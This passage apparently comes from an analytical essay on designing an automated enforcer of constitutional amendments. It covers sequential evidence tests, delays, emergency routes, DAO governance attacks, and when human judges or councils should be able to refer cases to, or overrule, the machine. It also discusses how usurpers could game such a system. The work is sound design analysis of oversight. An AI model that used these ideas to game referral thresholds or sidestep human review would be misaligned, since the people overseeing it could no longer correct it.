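With *a* at 0.1% and *b* at 5%, the upper limit is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950 and the lower limit is 0.05 / 0.999, or about 0.05. Suppose each record that confirms the vote has a likelihood ratio of 5, and each record that contradicts it has a ratio of 0.2. Four confirming records give a product of 625, which is below the upper limit. A fifth raises it to 3,125, so the enforcer accepts. Two contradicting records and no confirming ones give 0.04, which is below the lower limit, so the enforcer rejects.

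The upper limit works for the same reason as the limit of 1,000 on repeated submissions. A fake's running product has at most a 1 in 950 chance (about 0.1%) of reaching 950. The same reasoning in reverse gives the lower limit.

Suppose one independent record arrives each day, and the records for genuine amendments and fakes follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. A test with a fixed number of records needs 23 days to reach these error rates. By Wald's approximation, his sequential test takes an average of about 13 days for a genuine amendment and 6 days for a fake. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent evidence of this kind, no test with the same error rates needs fewer records on average.

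Wald's test can also measure how much evidence a month of silence provides. If people expose fakes at a rate of 10% a day and never mistake a genuine amendment for a fake, 30 days of silence are 20 times as probable under a genuine amendment as under a fake. Silence alone would take 69 days to reach a ratio of 950. At an exposure rate of 1%, the ratio is only 1.35 after 30 days and about 2 after 69. An enforcer that assumed a rate of 10% when a usurper had cut it to 1% would therefore accept the amendment after 69 days with almost no evidence. To avoid this, it should check whether people are free to speak, for example by asking legislators directly and checking whether the government's usual critics have gone silent.

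The test has no fixed end, however. If an archive has burned and the surviving records bring the product only to 125, it stays between the limits and the legislature waits indefinitely. This amounts to a false rejection, even though the system never issues a decision. An opponent could cause this deliberately by destroying records or supplying contradictory ones. Designers would have to set a deadline and decide what happens to any case still open at that point.

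The test also relies on the enforcer's own estimates of how strong each record is. A fixed delay protects against mistakes in those estimates, so an enforcer could use both the test and a delay. It would accept an amendment when the product reaches 950, keep updating the product during the delay, and suspend the amendment if later evidence brought the product back down.

### A second vote after an election

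Some constitutions use a much longer delay and end it with another vote. The constitutions of Iowa, Pennsylvania and Virginia required two successive legislatures to pass an amendment. Finland's parliament normally adopts an amendment by a simple majority, holds it until after the next election, and then needs two thirds of the votes to confirm it.

After an ordinary delay, an amendment takes effect unless someone intervenes, but if a second vote is required, it lapses unless a majority acts again. A usurper who forged the first vote would have to forge another or win the election between the votes. The newly elected members would be told of the first decision, and their predecessors could deny having made it. If the votes are two years apart, a forgery with a 1% chance of being exposed each day has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving until the second vote. If the daily chance is 0.1%,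 the forgery has a 48% chance of surviving, but it still needs the second vote to pass.

A second vote is harder for a genuine majority to get through than a delay of the same length. Supporters have to stay united through an election, and officials have another chance to make a mistake. Abuse survivors in Pennsylvania lost their amendment because officials did not publish a required notice between the two votes, and Iowa's liquor ban failed because the two legislatures' records did not match. An enforcer comparing two texts and two sets of votes would face the same problems.

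The second vote also does not restrain a party that expects to win the election by a wide margin. El Salvador's ruling party, which abolished term limits in 2025, could also have done so under the old procedure, which required votes by two successive legislatures, but it would have had to face the voters between the two votes.

### Repairs and emergencies

A delay before an amendment takes effect helps protect a constitution from bad changes, but it also slows the repair of mistakes. Compound, a lending service run by the votes of its token holders, had this problem in 2021. On 29 September, an update that voters had approved unanimously took effect, and a fault in it caused the service to pay some users far more of its tokens than it owed them. Morris (2021), in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*, reported that the founder, Robert Leshner, was asking recipients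 to return the money.

Nobody could stop the payments immediately because, as Leshner explained, Compound had no administrator's switch and any change needed a seven-day process (The Block, *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*). Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) recounts that the developers had introduced this process partly to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through. Leshner estimated that the fault could release at most 280,000 tokens, worth about $80 million, which was all that the faulty program held. But before the repair took effect, a transaction moved another 202,472 tokens into the program, and Forkast reported that four users soon took $21.5 million of them.

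The delay did, however, prevent a harmful repair from taking effect. Within hours of the discovery, a member proposed switching off all token payments. The proposal passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but the member then cancelled it because it would have broken several outside services that relied on the payments. Compound (2021) reported that a more careful repair passed without opposition and took effect on 8 October. Users eventually returned about 163,000 tokens and kept about 200,000, and another 130,000 never left the program.

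The original fault had also gone uncaught during the earlier delay, although anyone could inspect the proposal. People found the problem in the first repair within seven days, when everyone was looking for problems, but the same amount of time was too short for them to find the one in a routine update that nobody opposed.

Delay could do much more harm in some constitutional emergencies. Suppose an invading army has cut off the capital and the legislature needs to amend the rule that it may meet only there. If each day of delay does twenty times as much harm as in the earlier example, the best delay falls from 29 days to zero, even at an exposure rate of 10%. A delay also warns the people an amendment restrains. If the legislature votes to shorten the president's term, he still commands the army during a 30-day delay and could use it to arrest the members or force them to cancel the vote.

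Designers can provide a faster route, but a usurper will then try to use it, as Beanstalk's attacker did. Finland's constitution makes the faster route harder to use by requiring a larger majority. Its parliament can adopt an amendment without waiting for an election only if five sixths of the votes cast declare it urgent and two thirds then pass it. The larger majority also leaves room for error in the evidence. In the invented legislature of 200 members, five sixths is 167 votes, so up to 33 of the recorded votes could be false and the amendment would still have the 134 it needs.

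An emergency amendment could also expire after 60 days unless the legislature confirms it by the ordinary procedure. This limits how long a false acceptance lasts, provided that the usurper cannot use the 60 days to capture the legislature. The fast route should therefore exclude changes to elections, term limits or the amendment procedure. Temporary powers also tend to be extended. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws have come to depend on it.

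Compound's voters could have used a simpler arrangement, with a small group able to pause the faulty payments and a vote needed only for the permanent repair. Elem and Talmon recommend this kind of division between containing damage and making lasting changes. The constitutional equivalent would be a power to suspend a disastrous amendment for a few weeks, which is less dangerous to give to a few people than the power to write a new one.

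### When objections lengthen the delay

Some designers make the length of the delay depend on how many people object. Lido collects deposits of the cryptocurrency ether and uses them to help run the Ethereum network. Depositors bear the risk of a bad change to Lido's software, but holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on changes. Depositors may need weeks or months to withdraw their ether, and a hostile majority of LDO holders could change the rules in the meantime. Since June 2025, depositors have been able to object by locking up their deposits. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes the effects.

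| Share of all deposits locked in protest | Effect on an approved change |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | It takes effect after the ordinary wait of four days |
| From 1% to 10% | The wait grows from five extra days to a maximum of 45 |
| 10% when the wait ends | No change takes effect until the objectors have withdrawn their money |

The delay is therefore short for routine changes and long for disputed ones, and no one has to decide in advance which are which. Lido also ends each vote with a phase in which LDO holders can only object. Lido's *Governance Stack* describes this as a "better timelock" because it gives members time to respond to a last-minute surprise.

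When Lido proposed the system, a user asked whether a depositor who disliked a useful change could exploit the system to delay the decision. A member of the team replied in *LIP-28 Dual Governance* that this would be expensive, because even the shortest extension requires locking up 1% of all deposits. That would have been about $330 million when deposits totaled about $33 billion, the figure in the title of Runtime Verification's design review. The reviewers proved that objections below the 10% level can delay a change only for a limited time.

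Above that level the limit is less secure. Certora's *The Double-Edged DAO Sword*, an auditor's report on the system, found that an attacker could keep every change waiting by starting a new objection the moment the previous block ended. Lido has a committee that can force a blocked change through after a year, but Certora found a way around that too. The auditors also described a cheaper attack that could have blocked honest proposals by repeatedly prolonging the disruption with borrowed deposits. Borrowed money had also been used to pass a false proposal at Beanstalk. Lido responded to the auditors' finding by making objectors leave their deposits locked for a minimum time.

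The committee has 17 members, all outsiders, divided into three groups. Two groups must agree, so as few as six people can force a change through. A separate emergency committee of seven can suspend the whole system. Lido created the emergency committee for only one year, but in 2026 Lido's developers proposed extending its powers to June 2027, arguing that AI-assisted tools were finding flaws faster across the industry. All seven members agreed to continue.

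An automated enforcer could not safely copy Lido's thresholds. In a 200-member legislature, an amendment that just reaches two thirds, with 134 votes, can have up to 66 opponents. If 20 members (10%) could block it, the majority needed to prevent a block would in effect rise from 134 to 181. A low threshold works for Lido because objectors take their money and leave, after which the majority can proceed. Citizens who lose a constitutional vote usually stay and keep objecting. Charging them for objecting would discourage frivolous delays but give the rich more power to delay than the poor.

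The enforcer could instead count only objections that are evidence of fraud. Opposition to an amendment is not such evidence, since genuine amendments have opponents too. But if the record lists a legislator as voting yes and she says that she voted no or was not in the room, the enforcer has a reason to doubt the record. Suppose the record shows 140 votes in favour. Six such denials would still leave the 134 needed, but a seventh would put the result in doubt, and the enforcer could extend the delay by ten days while it examined recordings and questioned the other members.

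Opponents might persuade seven supporters to lie, particularly if the majority is narrow. They could not postpone the change forever if each amendment were allowed only one extension, unless someone produced new evidence. But a usurper would then know how long to hold out, so the enforcer should not accept an amendment just because the last extension has run out. If the evidence is still divided by then, more waiting is unlikely to settle it, and someone has to decide.

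## Referring doubtful amendments to human judges

Referral means handing a doubtful case to human judges instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the enforcer in the invented state has valid signatures for the repeal, but half the legislators it contacts do not answer. Judges could summon the clerk who kept the record and question the legislators who did not answer under oath. Hearings take time and judges also make mistakes, so designers have to decide which cases are doubtful enough to refer.

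### Two cut-offs instead of one

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition machine that may decline to classify an ambiguous pattern. In the simplest version, every mistake carries the same penalty, and the machine declines whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake. The machine then answers yes if the estimated probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and declines in between.

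Bao-Gang Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the rule for mistakes that differ in severity. Suppose a false acceptance has a loss of 10, a false rejection 1 and a referral 0.1. If *p* is the probability that the amendment is genuine, the formula gives an average loss of 10 × (1 − *p*) for accepting, *p* for rejecting and 0.1 for referring.

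- Accepting is cheaper than referring when 10 × (1 − *p*) < 0.1, so the enforcer accepts above 99%.
- Rejecting is cheaper than referring when *p* < 0.1, so it rejects below 10%.
- It refers everything in between.

With the same penalties for errors but no referral, the enforcer would use a single cut-off of 91%. The judges therefore take over the cases between 91% and 99%, which the enforcer would have accepted, and a much wider range that it would have rejected. The bell-curve model can be used to estimate the gain from referral, assuming that genuine scores centre on 3, half of purported amendments are genuine, and the judges never err.

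| | One cut-off | Two cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine amendments wrongly rejected | 23% | 1.3% |
| Fakes wrongly accepted | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Genuine amendments referred | None | 50% |
| Fakes referred | None | 22% |
| Average cost per amendment | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Half of all genuine amendments go to court in this example, which may be more than a country wants. Better records reduce that share. When genuine amendments score around 5, the enforcer refers only about 6% of them and 2% of fakes.

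The band between the cut-offs shrinks as the cost of referral rises. At a cost of 0.5, the enforcer accepts above 95% and rejects below 50%. At 0.8, the cut-offs are 92% and 80%. They meet at 91%, where accepting and rejecting both cost 10/11, or about 0.91, on average. The better of the two never costs more than that, so once referral costs 0.91, the enforcer should decide every case itself. In Hu's general form, this limit is the product of the two error costs divided by their sum.

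That cost has to include the judges' own mistakes. Suppose a hearing costs 0.1 and the judges decide wrongly 5% of the time, whether the amendment is genuine or fake. Referral then costs 0.1 + 0.05 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and the enforcer should accept above about 98% and reject below about 41%. The lower cut-off moves much further than the upper one. Referring an amendment that is probably fake is dangerous because the judges approve one fake in 20, while rejecting it would have done little harm. But even poor judges can help with the closest cases. At 91%, referral is still worthwhile if they are wrong up to about 44% of the time.

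*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the machine knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. The paper instead proposes limiting how many cases of each kind the machine may decline. *Classification with Rejection* sets a weaker requirement, that the machine know only on which side of a cut-off a case falls. With the figures above, an enforcer could confuse 30% with 60% and still make the same decision, because it refers both.

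The enforcer has to distinguish a 95% probability that an amendment should be accepted from a 99.5% probability. If it reports 99.5% when the truth is 95%, it accepts the amendment at an average loss of 0.5, when a referral would have meant a loss of 0.1. A country has too few amendments to check such estimates against, so designers have a reason to set the upper cut-off higher than the formula suggests, or to let people reopen cases the enforcer treated as clear.

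### California's petition check

Californians can propose a constitutional amendment by petition, and the state has long used two cut-offs to check the signatures. In 2026 a petition needed 874,641 valid signatures, 8% of the votes cast for governor in 2022. Counties first check a random sample. According to the California Secretary of State, a petition fails if the sample projects less than 95% of the required number and becomes eligible if it projects more than 110%. If the projection falls between those cut-offs, clerks check every signature.

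The projection has to correct for duplicate signatures. In the worked example in the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations*, a county receives 24,034 signatures and checks 3% of them, or 722. It finds 516 valid, which projects to 17,178 in the whole petition. It also finds two duplicates. Because a 3% sample seldom contains both copies of a repeated signature, each duplicate found represents about 1,075 in the whole petition. Subtracting these lowers the estimate by an eighth, to 15,028.

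Two petitions from 2026 show both routes. On 24 April the California Secretary of State (2026) announced that a voter identification proposal had passed the 110% mark of 962,106 valid signatures and that counties could stop checking. Backers of a proposal to make the University of California offer home loans to certain staff filed 1,265,584 signatures. The sample of 50,971 projected 955,368 valid ones, or 109.2% of the requirement, just under the mark. In July the state's initiative coordinator, Joan Hackeling (2026), used *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26186* to order a full check by 2 October.

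By a rough calculation from the county figures, the random error in that projection is about 5,000 signatures. The petition was about 80,000 above the requirement, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the surplus. California's band is far wider than sampling error requires. The state may also want to guard against other errors, such as those clerks in 58 counties make when judging handwriting, but the same clerks carry out the full check.

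The band is also lopsided, since a petition needs a margin of 10% to pass on the sample but fails if it is 5% short. That fits a state that would rather wrongly delay a measure than wrongly put one on the ballot. The harm from delay is limited because Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9031* gives counties 60 working days and allows them to stop once they have verified enough signatures, much as Wald's test stops when the evidence is sufficient.

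California can use a fixed band because the sample measures exactly what the law requires, the number of valid signatures. A full count resolves any doubt, and the clerks have far less at stake in the result than a president has in a term limit. An enforcer's cases may be doubtful because records are missing or rules are unclear, and judges cannot resolve those doubts by counting.

### When people should be able to overrule the machine

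Under Chow's rule, the machine selects which cases people see, so a forgery that scores 99.5% never reaches a judge. Designers might therefore let a council overrule the enforcer without waiting for a referral, but a usurper could then attack the council.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, modelled this choice for rollups in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025). Rollups are separate networks that process transactions and post the results to Ethereum. Automated proofs check the results, and a council of trusted people can correct the proofs if the software has a fault. Buterin compared a council of seven in which any four members have full control, a council of eight in which six must agree to override the software, and software that nobody can override.

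In the model, each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", meaning they sign wrong decisions and refuse to sign right ones.

1. The council of seven fails if at least four members are broken. The chance is 0.27%, and the quality of the software makes no difference.
2. The council of eight can force a wrong result by itself if at least six members are broken, which has a chance of 0.0023%. It also fails to correct a software fault if at least three are broken, because fewer than six sound members remain. The chance of that is 3.8%.
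3. With no override, the system fails whenever the software does.

If the software fails with probability *f*, the system with eight members fails with a probability of about 3.8% × *f* + 0.0023%. This is below 0.27% when *f* is below about 7%, so an override that needs six of eight is better than full control by four of seven. Having no override is better still when *f* is below about 0.0024%, or one failure in 41,000, because *f* is then less than 3.8% × *f* + 0.0023%.

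| Chance that the software fails | Four of seven in control | Six of eight can override | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

The automated checks that researchers have measured fail far more often than once in 41,000. The blockchain detector missed 1.7% of mismatched proposals, and OpenAI's trained model failed against about 12% of adaptive attacks. By Buterin's numbers, an override would be the better choice for an enforcer that failed at the first rate, and a council in full control would be better at the second.

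The result depends heavily on the assumption that members fail independently. Buterin acknowledges that they could collude, or that someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. If there were, say, a 1% chance that a single event, such as a purge, breaks the whole council, the council of eight would fail at least 1% of the time, more than 400 times its earlier minimum. Having no override would then be better whenever the software fails less than about 1.04% of the time. Adding members would not reduce this 1% risk, because the event would break them too.

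Rollup rules require at least three of the council's eight members, enough to block an override, to come from outside the main organisation. Buterin considers this helpful but far from perfect. He concludes that the risk of members failing together strengthens the case for relying less on the council, but he warns against removing the override before engineers have hardened the software.

The model combines members who go silent with members controlled by a usurper, but for a constitution it helps to separate them. A silent member can stop the council from correcting a mistake but cannot cause one, while a controlled member can do both. If silence were the only danger, an override would never make matters worse, so the argument against one rests entirely on capture, the control of a council or court by the people it is meant to check.

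Buterin also describes an arrangement that works like referral. Two separate proof systems check each result, and the council chooses between their answers only if they disagree. Suppose each proof system fails 1% of the time, independently. They disagree in about 2% of cases, and both fail in 0.01%. If a council of seven settles the disagreements, the whole arrangement fails about 0.015% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that the entire council is captured, the failure rate rises only to about 0.035%, because a captured council can decide only the cases where the proof systems disagree. The rate is 1.04% for a council of eight that can override at will.

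This advantage disappears if the usurper can create disagreements. Someone who controls the council needs to deceive only one of the two enforcers to bring a forged amendment before friendly judges. Two enforcers that consult the same database also tend to fail together, without disagreeing.

### Vetoes in blockchain organisations

DAOs provide evidence about human checks on automated voting. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 28 incidents in Feichtinger and colleagues' survey and classed 16 as governance attacks, meaning that a different governance mechanism would have prevented them. Six of the 16 exploited faults in the voting software. In the other ten, the attackers acquired enough voting tokens to pass what they wanted.

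Five of those ten attacks failed, and in each a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. The other five succeeded, including one on Yuan Finance, where someone had a veto but did not use it. If the other four victims had no such person, human checks stopped five of the six attacks on organisations that had them, and all four attacks on organisations without them succeeded. These are very small numbers, and attackers may have chosen organisations that looked unprotected.

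A veto might have stopped an attack on Compound in July 2024. The attackers had accumulated tokens over four months and lost two votes before they won a third, and opponents had paid less attention to each attempt. About 82% of the 682,191 votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Nobody had the authority to cancel it. Compound's members later voted to give someone a veto.

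The study did not count good proposals that a veto wrongly blocked. It reports that Venus, a lending service, cancelled a proposal to hand over control of its treasury after a majority of the votes had supported it. Most people would approve of the cancellation, but an outsider who saw only the vote could not have distinguished it from an official overruling the members. Such a veto reduces false acceptance but can only add to false rejection, because someone who holds only a veto cannot help when an enforcer wrongly refuses a genuine amendment.

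Some DAOs call on outsiders only when members dispute a result. Anyone may put down a deposit and declare the outcome of a vote. If someone else puts down a deposit to challenge it, a court decides and the loser forfeits their deposit. The court usually consists of people who hold tokens in a different organisation. Pahari and colleagues note that this makes the judges less likely to share the members' interests, but gives outsiders a say in the members' affairs.

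### Courts that resisted and courts that gave way

Members of Buterin's council fail at random, whereas judges come under the most pressure when a leader has the most to gain. Several courts have had to rule on the validity of a constitutional change while the leader who wanted it was in office.

In May 1996 an elected assembly in South Africa adopted a new constitution with about 86% of its members in favour. The parties had agreed beforehand on 34 principles that the text must satisfy, and had made the Constitutional Court responsible for checking that it did. In September the court refused to certify the text despite the large majority, partly because the amendment clause, section 74, lacked the special procedures that the principles required. The assembly revised the text, and the court certified it in December.

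In 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe. It had approved a second term five years earlier. The irregularities it found included overspending on collecting signatures and a change Congress had made to the wording citizens signed. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

A court can correctly find that a constitutional change is invalid and still let it stand, as the Philippine Supreme Court did in *Javellana v. Executive Secretary*. Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972, and the following January he replaced a planned secret ballot on a new constitution with a show of hands in local assemblies. He announced nearly 15 million votes in favour and fewer than 750,000 against. Six of the ten justices held that the constitution had not been validly ratified. But six, not all the same ones, also voted to dismiss the case,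 and the court declared that there was "no further judicial obstacle" to treating the new constitution as in force.

Honduras's constitution forbids presidential re-election and forbids amending that rule. In 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. Hernández had led Congress in 2012, when it dismissed four of the chamber's five judges. In Bolivia, voters narrowly refused in 2016 to let Evo Morales run for a fourth term. The following year the constitutional tribunal lifted the term limit, reasoning that it violated his human right to stand for office. An automated enforcer that correctly refused an amendment in either country, but then obeyed the court, would still have let the president run.

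These cases are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often courts resist. Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) surveyed presidents since 2000 more systematically in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in power, and about two thirds of these attempts succeeded. Most sought a constitutional amendment, while others persuaded courts to reinterpret the limit, installed a loyal successor or postponed elections. None simply ignored the constitution. Courts seldom stopped them, though Colombia's was the main exception. Widespread popular resistance caused most of the failures.

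That pattern is discouraging for referral. The presidents in the survey took care to act through legal forms, so an enforcer would have received proper-looking documents, and judges would often have endorsed them. The public was a better check than the courts, and automation may weaken that check. A defender of referral can answer that the survey counts only attempts, so it misses any presidents who never tried because they expected the judges to refuse.

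South Africa's court also had unusual advantages. All sides had agreed on the test and the judge before they knew what the text would say, and the assembly could correct the defects and resubmit the text within months. Designers of an enforcer could copy those conditions by deciding in advance who will hear a referred case, what question they must answer, and how the losing side may try again.

### Judges who are captured, silent or overwhelmed

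Davidson told Filan that a head of state who wants to remove checks on his power typically fills the courts with loyalists. El Salvador's ruling party did this in May 2021, replacing the constitutional judges on the first day of its majority. By September the new judges had cleared Bukele to seek a second consecutive term.

Chow's rule can account for the risk that judges are captured. In this example, the losses are still 10, 1 and 0.1, captured judges would approve any fake, and honest judges never err.

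| Chance that the judges are captured | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 99% |
| 10% | 55% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 89% or more | 91% | 91% |

If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the judges are captured, the enforcer should not refer any amendment that is more likely fake than genuine, though it should still refer fairly convincing ones. The relevant figure is the chance of capture given that the amendment is fake. This may be much higher than the general chance, since a usurper who controls the judges has more reason to forge an amendment. Captured judges might also refuse genuine amendments that limit the ruler, which the table leaves out.

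Designers can make capture slower and more visible. The enforcer could draw a panel by lot from judges appointed by several bodies, leaving out anyone who took office after the current president. The exclusion would have kept El Salvador's new judges off the panel. But relying on earlier appointees creates a different bias. A reforming majority that had just won power would have its amendments judged by its opponents' appointees, and those opponents would have reason to keep the panel as it is.

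Judges may also fail to answer. A court may decline to rule because it regards the question as political, as the United States Supreme Court did with part of a dispute over ratification in *Coleman v. Miller* in 1939, or the police may have arrested the judges. The enforcer could then fall back on the single cut-off of 91%, but a usurper whose forgery had reached 95% would gain by silencing the court. If the enforcer instead always treated silence as rejection, a president could silence the court to block an amendment limiting his own power.

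When the judges do not respond, their silence is evidence, and its meaning depends on who benefits from the amendment. Suppose the enforcer is 95% confident that an amendment extending the president's term is genuine, which is odds of 19 to 1. If judges disappear 15 times as often when such an amendment is fake as when it is genuine, their disappearance lowers the odds to about 1.3 to 1, or 56%, and the enforcer should reject the amendment. If the amendment shortens the term of a president who controls the police, missing judges may point to sabotage of a genuine vote. Substitute judges, some of them living abroad, would make it harder to block a ruling in either case. The enforcer must also verify that a ruling came from the judges, since a usurper can forge rulings too, although questioning nine judges directly is easier than questioning 200 legislators.

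A large number of cases would slow even honest judges. The lower cut-off reduces the caseload by keeping crude forgeries out of court. In the bell-curve example, the enforcer still refers 22% of ordinary fakes, so 1,000 of them would produce about 220 hearings. At 20 hearings a year, those would take 11 years.

As the queue grows, each referral costs more, so Chow's rule narrows the band of amendments sent to judges from both ends. At a referral cost of 0.5, the enforcer would accept without a hearing any amendment it rated more than 95% likely to be genuine. A usurper could therefore get a forgery rated at 96% accepted by flooding the court with other amendments. Designers could prevent this by letting a long queue raise only the lower cut-off. Some genuine but poorly documented amendments would then fail without a hearing, and their supporters would have to collect better proof.

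The court could also start with the cases where a hearing would help most. With these values, referring an amendment at 91% lowers the expected loss by about 0.81 compared with the best automatic decision, while referring one at 50% lowers it by 0.4 and one at 20% by only 0.1. Deposits like those in the DAOs would deter frivolous filings, but they would favour the rich, as would a charge for objecting to an amendment.

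### Predicting what good-faith judges would decide

Davidson tentatively suggests that the AI predict how judges acting in good faith would decide. This would give the enforcer an answer when real judges are captured, silent or overwhelmed. The enforcer could make a prediction in seconds, and threats against judges would not change it. Engineers could test the enforcer's predictions on old cases kept out of its training.

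Many disputes are about what the rules require, as Pennsylvania's was, and a system that had studied many rulings might predict the outcome of those well. But real judges can also obtain new evidence, for example by ordering a clerk to produce the original paper or noticing that a witness is lying. A prediction made from the enforcer's own file adds no evidence, so it cannot resolve a doubt about whether the vote took place. If one model did both the enforcing and the predicting, the prediction would also repeat the enforcer's mistakes, which is the shared failure that undermines Buterin's council.

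Honest judges can disagree. Virginia's court split four to three on the state's redistricting amendment, so a perfect prediction of its vote would have shown only that the question was close. Colombia's court allowed President Uribe one re-election but refused him another in 2010, and a system trained on its earlier rulings could reasonably have predicted either result in the second case. Someone also has to decide which judges are acting in good faith. A government that controls the training data could include its own appointees, much as it could pack a real court.

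*Javellana* shows why it matters whether a system predicts a court's order or its findings. A system that predicted the order would have predicted a dismissal, and the enforcer would have obeyed Marcos, whereas one that predicted the justices' finding would have treated the ratification as invalid. The justices may have held back partly because they had no way to make a president ruling under martial law give way. That reason doesn't apply to an enforcer that commands the army, so designers who adopt this idea should have it predict what judges would find to be true, not what they would dare to order.

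The enforcer might instead compare each real ruling with its prediction and treat a difference as a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 court in 20 is captured, and that rulings differ from the prediction 10% of the time in honest courts and 80% of the time in captured ones. About 70% of the rulings that differ would then come from honest courts. An enforcer that ignored all of these rulings would usually be overruling honest judges, so a difference justifies only a second hearing before a different panel.
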